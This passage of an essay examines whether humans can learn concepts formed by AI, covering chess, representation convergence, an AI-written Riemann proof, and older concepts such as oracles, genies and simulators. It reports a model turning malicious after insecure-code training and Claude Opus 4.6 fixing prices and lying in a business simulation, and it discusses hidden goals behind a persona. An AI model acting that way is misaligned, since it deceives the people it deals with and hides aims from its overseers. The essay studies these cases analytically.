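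The study also had no control group for the grandmasters, although it had one for the snapshot of AlphaZero. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious moves. They fairly describe the study as a proof of concept. The results make it plausible that experts can learn something from AlphaZero in a short time, but do not show how much.

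One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, Black drives the bishop away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have reached in one move. The detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

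Every part of that plan has a name in ordinary chess language, but the way the parts combined surprised the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody can define, a bit like Carey's pupils when they first use a formula.

The study provides little evidence about cognitive closure, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach. They meant the first filter to remove concepts that apply to only one position or have no use. But it would also have removed any concept too hard to learn from a few examples, which is the kind McGinn's argument is about.

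### Do capable systems end up with the same concepts?

People would have less to learn if machines arrived at human concepts anyway, and the evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read from the trained network, although it was trained without human games or any reward for playing like a person. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

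The general claim that AI models converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality", which it compares to the world outside Plato's cave. One test used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the pictures that a vision model treated as most similar to it, and for its caption, the captions that a language model treated as most similar. They then counted how many of the listed captions belonged to the listed pictures. If each list has ten items and three match, the overlap is 0.3. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists tended to match those of vision models, even though it had been trained only on text.

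Huh and colleagues explain this by arguing that the more tasks a model must do well, the fewer representations will suffice, and that larger networks are more likely to find one of them. They accept that models with different senses may never represent the world in exactly the same way, since touch, for instance, can convey a ball's shape but not its colour.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent agreement between networks is an artifact of their size. Wide networks look similar by chance on many measures. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper networks tends to be higher even if they have nothing in common. To see how high the scores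 get by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each item had the wrong partner.

After this correction, the overall similarity between models mostly stopped growing with their size. Different models still placed the same items close together, but not at the same distances. Similarly, a metro map and a street map of the same city show the same stations next to each other, but at different distances.

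Later studies disagree about how far to trust even this. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between neighbours collapses when researchers use many more pictures, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found shared structure on a large scale as well. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that these studies conflict partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of a thousand pictures, but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can reverse a trend, as it did for one family of language models, from 0.68 to −0.85. They conclude that whether the overall structure converges remains an open question.

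Agreeing about neighbours is a weak way of sharing concepts. Phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier agreed that burning resembles rusting, so they would have scored well on a test like this one, but they disagreed about what happens in both processes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that the apparent agreement may partly consist of spurious correlations, and suggests studying how a model uses its representations when it performs a task.

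*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a test of this kind. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each class of object a vision model can recognise. A single rotation roughly maps one model's directions onto the other's, and it also works for words they did not use to find it. When they rotated a word's direction into an image generator, the object in the picture changed. This is better evidence of shared concepts than a list of neighbours, because it concerns what the models do. But the method starts from words and classes that people chose, so it cannot find a concept that people have no word for.

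*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they converge in how they represent a question but not in how they get from there to an answer. Untrained networks were even more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. That comparison is hard to interpret because it relies on one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in wide networks. Still, two models can be alike because people built them in similar ways.

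### Are today's models confined to human concepts?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers have no consensus on what the models converge to. It could be the structure of the world, as Huh and colleagues think, or the structure of human descriptions of it, since people wrote the text and chose the photographs used to train the models.

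Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that fits the second possibility. Under this hypothesis, which they call the *abstraction barrier*, models that learn mainly from human text may be unable to go beyond the concepts in it. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, proposed the hypothesis and argues that computation alone cannot produce basic new concepts, because something that has experiences must first turn the physical world into symbols.

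To illustrate, they imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. This is an intuition, though historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, could help test it. The example also overlooks that Newton, who had read only pre-Newtonian books too, could do experiments with prisms and pendulums. It may therefore show that a mind needs to observe the world to form new concepts, rather than that human text confines it.

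If the barrier is real, people should be able to learn the concepts of today's models fairly easily, because those concepts came from people. The models' advantage would be speed and memory, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Genewein and colleagues add that many such systems working together might still achieve far more than any human organisation.

The barrier could become less relevant as training changes. Genewein and colleagues note that developers have started to spend as much computing power on later stages of training as on learning from human text, and sometimes more. These later stages often include trial and error on artificial tasks. AlphaZero learned entirely by trial and error, and its queen sacrifices suggest that such training can take a system beyond what people know. But chess is an easy case. People had already supplied the squares, the pieces and the definition of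 winning, so AlphaZero didn't have to work out from raw sensory input that pieces exist.

Genewein and colleagues also expect that new concepts of nature will need to be tested in physical experiments, which take time however fast the AI is. If so, they would arrive at roughly the speed of experimental science, and people would have some time to learn them. New mathematical concepts would not be delayed in this way, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory.

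### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than √*x* multiplied by the logarithm of *x*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263.

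On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it with Claude, the company's AI system. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof is correct.

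Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but little about why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no version of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and said he couldn't have produced a readable one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. The proof is actually about 60,000 pages long, and would take more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day.

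Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so its length may be a poor guide to how hard the ideas are. Experts have also had very little time to study it. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians gathered in Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about it. Landymore mentions another mathematician who says he has his own proof, in under a thousand pages. If that proof is correct, people may learn why the hypothesis is true without understanding Claude's proof.

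De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the AI's doesn't qualify. They are proposing to revise the concept of proof. A proof used to make mathematicians certain that a theorem was true, and it usually showed them why. Lean can now provide the certainty without the explanation, much as a ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working. If "proof" meant only arguments that people understand, the word would still imply an explanation, but mathematicians would need another word for what Alpöge released, which establishes the theorem's truth at least as firmly as a human referee could.

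In a lecture from the summer of 2026 that McBurnett quotes, the Fields medallist Terence Tao said mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and checking proofs. The last stage of digestion is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Digestion would also help to show whether people can understand a machine's ideas. People can hardly simplify an argument without understanding much of it. If experts simplified an AI-written proof, they would show that they could grasp its ideas, even if none of them had thought of those ideas before.

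The Riemann proof does not show that AI has formed a concept that people lack. The hypothesis is about things that mathematicians defined long ago, and Lean accepts a new definition only if it is built from earlier ones, so in principle a reader could trace everything in the proof back to familiar concepts. But most new concepts in mathematics can be traced back in this way. In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson reported that he could not follow a paper by Évariste Galois about which equations have solutions of a certain form. Galois relied on what we now call a group, which takes a few lines to define in terms that Poisson knew. The difficult part was seeing that the definition was worth making. Undergraduates now learn it in a term.

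Other proofs are hard to follow only because they are long. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking nearly 2,000 configurations. Other mathematicians later reduced these to 633, but the proof still needs a computer, and nobody thinks it contains a hidden concept like Galois's.

It is too early to say which of these the Riemann proof resembles. If mathematicians shorten it to a few hundred pages by introducing a definition that nobody had thought of, then Claude's proof relied on a new concept that people could learn. If it stays long, it may be a mass of routine cases, or it may rely on a concept that nobody has picked out of the 17 million lines, and Lean would accept the proof either way.

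## How earlier concepts of AI have fared

Some older concepts of AI have already been tested. In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers had to describe advanced AI before anyone had built it, and few of them expected so many abilities to come from training a program to predict text. When language models arrived, some of the researchers' predictions proved false and some of their concepts fit badly. People who argue about this record often don't distinguish the false predictions from the badly fitting concepts.

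### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises most of the scheme.

| Type | What it does | A rough present-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | A chatbot that explains a medical test |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | A coding agent told to fix a bug |
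| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range aims | An agent left to run a business |
| Tool | Performs a task without pursuing a goal | A route planner |

Bostrom thought that each type could more or less do the work of the others, so he saw them mainly as different ways to control AI. People could confine an oracle, for instance, or have a genie describe its plan before acting. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers spent much of the 2010s arguing about which design was safest.

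Yudkowsky argued that even an oracle would need goals, because only a powerful goal-directed process could plan how to acquire knowledge and pick a few good answers out of a vast number of bad ones. He thought people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. But language models got most of their knowledge from *pre-training*, in which developers choose a huge amount of text and adjust a network to predict each next word more accurately. Yudkowsky's argument fits today's research agents better, since they choose which pages to open.

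In *Simulators*, published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, a writer known as Janus argued that OpenAI's GPT models fit none of the earlier types. A model that has only been pre-trained continues a text in a way that is probable given what people have written. If the text is a quiz that a confused student is filling in, a good continuation contains mistakes, so the model is not an oracle. It can write the lines of a murderer and a detective in the same scene, and neither character's goal is the model's own. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern how people move but do not have those people's goals. Janus called the model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*.

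In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest describing a chatbot as playing a role. We can then use words like "believes" and "wants" about the character without applying them to the program. They add that the chatbot plays the role like an improviser who hasn't settled who the character is.

The game of Twenty Questions illustrates this. Suppose there are a million possible objects and each answer rules out half of those left, so that about 30 remain after fifteen answers. A person answering the questions has had one object in mind all along, but a chatbot may have had none. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the fifteen answers.

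Shanahan and colleagues concluded that a chatbot has no true voice of its own beneath the role it plays, but they limited this account to models that have had only pre-training. They also pointed out that a chatbot could easily avoid the Twenty Questions problem by writing down the object it has chosen in a hidden monologue. Many current models do write such a monologue before they answer, so the game no longer distinguishes people from machines as clearly.

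### The character and the machine

After pre-training, developers give commercial models extensive further training, rewarding some answers over others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the idea of a simulated character still applies after this *post-training*. They say that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story.

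This account makes sense of a strange result from 2025. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code had no such effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who quietly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is just being helpful, so the two kinds of training suggest different characters. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this from Bostrom's four types.

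The concept has also become a working part of engineering. *R²A* (2026) divides a model's behaviour into two steps, selecting a persona and then acting it out. The probability of a given behaviour is the sum, over all personas, of

P(persona) × P(behaviour given that persona).

Suppose a model that checks programs plays a careful reviewer 70 per cent of the time and a hasty one 30 per cent of the time. If the careful reviewer finds a particular bug with probability 0.9 and the hasty one with probability 0.4, the model finds it with probability 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. An engineer can then ask whether the 0.25 probability of missing the bug comes mostly from the model choosing the wrong character or from it playing the right one badly.

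Other evidence fits the idea less well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose their own goals differently from people. Instructing the models to act as human participants made little difference. Marks and colleagues' general explanation for such cases is that a model may be trying to portray a humanlike character but lack the ability to do it well. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any behaviour that no person would show could be explained as a poor portrayal.

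They are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system that has goals. One view is that the model is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. Another is that the model is like a *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own alien aims. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters. If developers trained a model to keep users talking, for example, the mechanism might switch personalities until one held the user's attention, although none of the personalities had that goal.

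In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks. One task was a calculation about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and the other was working out how to poison a city's water supply, which it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It wrote the result that selected the dice task 88 per cent of the time and the result that selected the poisoning task 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 variants it continued to favour the preferred task, while the same model before post-training gave each result a probability of around one half.

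A neutral simulator of a fair coin should have stayed near one half, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. But the result doesn't establish that there is a monster behind the mask, because a model that had learned to write stories in which things go well for the Assistant would produce similar numbers.

Much of the older vocabulary has become useful again for describing agents. A coding agent searches through files to finish its job, and knowing its goal helps predict what it will do next. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character, as happened with game-playing programs that learned from scratch. But they had not noticed their account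 becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

The concept of a goal has held up, but people now disagree about what has the goal. Bostrom's four types have held up less well as kinds of machine, because the same model can answer a question, carry out an order and run a simulated business within an hour. They work better as descriptions of how people deploy a model. *Superintelligence 15* had suggested placing AI systems on two scales, one for how goal-directed a system is and one for how much say people have in what it does. Those scales apply easily to today's agents. For example, an engineer who decides how often an agent must ask for permission is choosing a point on the second scale.

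### The genie that understood the wish

In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone asks a genie to get his mother away from the centre of a building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a similar example from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In both stories, the instruction leaves something out. Soares called the *Fantasia* example fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

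Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished the problem of specifying human values, or producing a function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, from the problem of making an AI care about that function. He thought GPT-4 was close to solving the first problem, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible opinion on whether it was good. GPT-4 also usually did what users meant, even when they worded their requests loosely.

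By Barnett's account, the researchers replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values. They said the hard part was getting it to care about those values, since a system could pass any quiz about them without caring. Barnett accepted that they had never predicted AI would fail to understand human values, but he thought they had also expected those values to be difficult to specify, and he quoted them as evidence. Soares had written in 2016 that it would not be easy to extract preferences safely from a model of a person. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had written an essay about a genie that knows but doesn't care, and Barnett pointed out that this genie cares a lot about its literal instructions and is indifferent only to what their author meant.

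Barnett seems to be right about the history. The mistake he identifies was partly about which abilities would arrive first. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were so, a machine that could understand a wish would arrive too late to help anyone write a safer wish. Bensinger later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general.

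The prediction's failure does not settle whether alignment is easier. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a sensible person, but one plan in a thousand is a terrible one that it gives top marks. If a program generates ten plans and picks the one with the highest mark, the chance that they include such a plan is about 1 per cent. If it generates ten thousand, they will probably include about ten. A rating can therefore be good enough for advice but too poor for a powerful search to maximise. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and that Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements an ordinary person would make. This reply addresses what MIRI asked for in the past, but it does not make the program less likely to pick a terrible plan.

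Older discussions also relied on a mistaken concept of how an AI would hold its goal. They pictured a powerful search with a separate place for a goal, which the programmers would fill. Soares's diagram in his talk had one arrow for choosing the objective and another for connecting it to the search. A language model has no such place. Its developers train one network to both judge and act, and they shape its behaviour with examples and rewards. "The AI's utility function" therefore doesn't refer to any part of the system that an engineer could open and edit.

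But the distinction between specifying values and caring about them has survived, and both sides of the dispute rely on it. The price-fixing in the business simulation also looks a little like Mickey's broom. The model was told to maximise profit and did so in ways that most business owners would say they did not want. Since current models usually interpret everyday requests sensibly, the old stories may describe systems that people optimise for a single number better than they describe chatbots.

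### The moving line of AGI

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI is already intelligent, let alone generally intelligent. Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 in 2023 as an early and incomplete form of AGI, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said such systems were not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks people disagree because "intelligence" covers several things, including performance, reasoning and the efficient use of resources. Giving each its own name would make much of the disagreement more precise.

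That would help, but some of the disagreement was about facts. LeCun also said that the systems could not plan or reason well. That claim could be wrong however we define intelligence, and it looks less accurate now than when he made it.

Several groups have tried to make AGI easier to recognise. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and there are higher levels above that. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) used a psychological theory of human abilities to choose ten areas, which it weighted equally. A system that matched a well-educated adult in all of them would score 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new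 long-term memories.

In the 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a resemblance to human thought, or every ability, since no individual person can do everything.

These definitions can classify the same system differently even when everyone agrees about what it does. An example would be a system that equals the best experts in nine of the ten areas but can't retain anything it learns.

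| Source | What it asks for | The forgetful expert |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | A high rank on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | High on most tasks, but doubtful because new skills don't last |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The level of a well-educated adult in ten areas | 90 per cent |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad and fairly deep competence, with gaps allowed | Generally intelligent |

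None of these verdicts is obviously wrong. An employer would care that the system forgets, because it would have to relearn the job every morning. A philosopher might reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. The three definitions are rival conceptions of AGI, and which is best depends on how it will be used.

A deeper problem is that the concept of intelligence relies on a regularity in people. Someone who does well at one mental task usually does fairly well at others, so a short test can stand in for many untested abilities. Nguyen contrasts people's fairly smooth progress from beginner to expert with the "jagged" abilities of AI systems. Some models have solved research-level problems in mathematics, and some have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Either result is a much weaker guide to the other in a machine than it would be in a person. The fault lies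 in the concept, which was useful partly because it assumed that abilities go together, and that assumption doesn't hold as well for AI systems.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's score is the share it fixes. For a time, developers used that score to measure how well models could program. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

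The second flaw can make a high score suspicious. If the tests reject correct solutions to one problem in ten, a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems would score about 90 per cent, and a model that scored 97 per cent would probably have memorised some of the expected answers. The benchmark stopped being useful, but the concept of programming ability remained useful, since people relied on it to identify the benchmark's flaws.

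People have kept using the term "AGI" while changing what they mean by it, so two researchers may use it in different senses without noticing. The US order that renamed AI "super intelligence" instead changed the term and kept the legal definition. A lawyer can work with the new label as long as that definition is written down.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes may be more likely than the familiar picture of AGI as one great step after which everything is different. They point out that even if models stopped improving, today's abilities could become cheap enough for almost anyone to use on a large scale, which they call "cognitive industrialization". Someone could plan for that without deciding whether AGI had arrived. The term "AGI" still works well enough as a name for a research ambition, but it is a poor trigger for a law or a contract.

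### Wrong dates and wrong words

Forecasts have a mixed record. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk, had researchers score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), he judged that Asimov did rather well and Heinlein badly. Dan Luu, a software engineer, was harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), counting only about 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's predictions as correct. The scores depend heavily on how generously the judge reads vague predictions.

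Some forecasts clearly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answers were 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reports that the experts had put the probability of this happening by then at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent.

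Both groups' forecasts were badly wrong, but their concepts were sound. Everyone knew what a gold medal was, and nobody had to reinterpret the question to see that the result had come earlier than predicted. If anything, such a clear failure counts in the concept's favor, because a vaguer concept would have let the forecasters claim they had been right in some sense.

People did change what they took the medal to mean. Many had assumed that a machine able to win one would be close to doing everything else a clever person can do. They inferred this from human mathematicians, and the inference failed for the same reason that a single test score is a poor guide to a machine's other abilities.

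A forecast can also change a great deal while its central concept stays the same. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

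Such a large revision is a reason to distrust any precise date, including the new one, but not the milestone itself. The size of the revision can be measured only because the milestone stayed the same. The milestone might still fail in a way that the dates would not reveal. "Replace the best researchers" assumes that the researcher's job will stay recognisable until a machine can do all of it. If AI takes over the coding first, then the experiments, and people spend their days choosing between its proposals, two observers with the same records might disagree about whether the replacement had happened.

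This suggests that the number of forecasts careful judges can't agree how to score is a better sign of a flawed concept than the number that turn out wrong. A flawed concept can also produce accurate forecasts. Von Foerster's population formula worked well for decades even though it implied that the population would become infinite.

Scoring forecasts misses some failures of earlier concepts, because it covers only the questions people thought to ask. In 2014 a forecaster could have given a date for the first oracle or the first genie, two of Bostrom's four types of AI, and judges could have argued about it afterwards. Nobody was asking whether a program that predicts text would take on a malicious character if its developers trained it on insecure code. Anyone could have written that question in ordinary English, but there was no reason to, because none of the four types included the idea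 of a machine whose behaviour depends on which character it is playing.

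## How to reason when some possibilities have not been thought of

Researchers who had to choose between oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools were working from an incomplete list. Stanford (2006) argues in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that the best scientists of the past often did the same. He considers this the most substantial threat to the belief that successful theories are true. In Kuhn's account, a revolution requires a rival theory that scientists can switch to. Stanford is interested in the years before anyone had thought of the rival, even though the evidence supported it about as well as the accepted theory.

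One of his examples is the German biologist August Weismann, who wanted to know how a single fertilised egg can produce both muscle and nerve. Weismann thought a cell's hereditary material determines what the cell becomes. Since the cells of an embryo become different from each other, he concluded that this material must break up as the embryo develops, leaving each kind of cell with only its own part. Biologists now know that nearly every cell keeps the complete set of genes and uses only some of them. Weismann missed this possibility because he pictured the hereditary material as something a cell uses up.

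Weismann was asking "what else could it be?", and the answer to that question can be wrong if the list of alternatives is incomplete. Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle must have goals had the same weakness, because his list left out pre-training on text.

*Presume It Not* re-examines the same nineteenth-century research on heredity and defends the biologists. It argues that biologists have long known the danger of accepting a theory just because it is the best explanation on offer. They look for more direct evidence of the cause where they can, and otherwise make modest claims. This is a good approach for anyone studying an existing AI system, because they can examine its internals and experiment on it. It is less helpful for superintelligence, since there is nothing to examine yet.

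Another reply is that science has improved and far more people now look for alternatives. Stanford argues in a later article that today's scientific communities are more vulnerable than earlier ones. He links this to professional careers and peer review, which can discourage researchers from departing far from accepted theory. Both sides could be right, since a larger community may find more variations on its current theories and still be slow to find a replacement.

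### Leaving room for something else

Missing hypotheses cause a particular problem for anyone who reasons with probabilities. Bayes' rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*).

P(*E* | *H*), the *likelihood*, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. To get P(*E*), we multiply each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood and add up the results. The sum has to include every hypothesis that might be true, but we can't work out what an unstated hypothesis predicts, so we have no likelihood for it.

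We can still compare two stated hypotheses, because P(*E*) is the same for both and cancels out. We might find that one is three times as probable as the other, but without P(*E*) we can't say whether their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.06 and 0.02.

The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate, in 1970, of adding a *catch-all hypothesis* to the list of hypotheses, which says that the truth is something not listed. For example, suppose an astronomer in 1859 is trying to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and gives a probability of 0.9 to unseen matter near the sun and 0.1 to something else. Decades of searching then find nothing. Such a thorough search would have a 5 per cent chance of missing the matter if it existed, and would certainly find nothing if it didn't. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of finding nothing gives 0.045 for unseen matter and 0.1 for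 something else, so the probability of "something else" rises to about 0.69.

The catch-all has now been useful, since it gives the astronomer a reason to look for a new theory. But it doesn't identify that theory, and it has no definite likelihood for most other evidence. For example, general relativity makes a discrepancy of 43 seconds of arc per century almost certain, while countless other possible theories make it almost impossible. An astronomer who had thought of none of these theories could not have averaged over them to find how probable the discrepancy would be if its cause were something nobody had thought of.

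Philosophers also disagree about whether the catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that "everything not on my list" seems to require a grasp of the full set of possibilities, which the person lacks. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that catch-all propositions are not defective and that ordinary probability theory is well suited to them. Steele and Stefánsson concede that propositions can be more or less abstract and that people have opinions about many things they can't describe precisely. They still deny that everyone must always include a catch-all, because someone who doesn't suspect that anything is missing isn't reasoning with one.

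People planning for AI have good reason to suspect that they have missed something, so it seems sensible to include a catch-all for possibilities they haven't thought of. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose basing its probability on experience. If three of someone's last ten forecasts failed because of something they hadn't considered, 0.3 is a reasonable starting point, though a poor one if the next question is much stranger than the last ten.

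### When the list gets longer

*Awareness growth* means coming to consider a possibility one had not thought of before. It differs from ordinary learning, in which evidence changes the probability of a possibility already under consideration. The best-known rule for awareness growth, proposed by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) in *Reverse Bayesianism*, is that the new possibility should take probability from the old ones without changing the ratios between their probabilities.

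Suppose someone in 2014 expects the first very capable AI to be an oracle with probability 0.5, a genie with probability 0.3 and a sovereign with probability 0.2. She then hears about simulators and assigns them a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the original three must now sum to 0.8, so she multiplies each by 0.8.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Genie | 0.3 | 0.24 |
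| Sovereign | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Simulator | – | 0.2 |

An oracle is still 5/3 times as probable as a genie. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because the method reverses ordinary learning. If she later rules out simulators, Bayes' rule divides the other probabilities by 0.8 and returns them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how probable simulators should be, so the 0.2 has to come from somewhere else.

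The rule is appealing because just thinking of simulators seems to give no reason to prefer oracles to genies. But a new possibility should sometimes change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you that she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your birthday party. This suggestion makes an affair less probable relative to their being just good friends.

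The chatbot LaMDA raised a similar puzzle when it claimed to be a person. Someone who knew that nobody had scripted these claims might have found them hard to explain unless LaMDA was conscious. The idea that a program can play a character offers another explanation, so learning of it should lower that person's probability that LaMDA was conscious, even though they had already considered that it might not be.

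Two examples in Mahtani (2020), *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, cast doubt on whether any simple formula could replace the rule. In one, you are staying in a flat with a tenant, Bob, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you assume that the tails side shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in both cases, sensible probabilities might be as follows.

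| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is singing? | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| How will the coin land? | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

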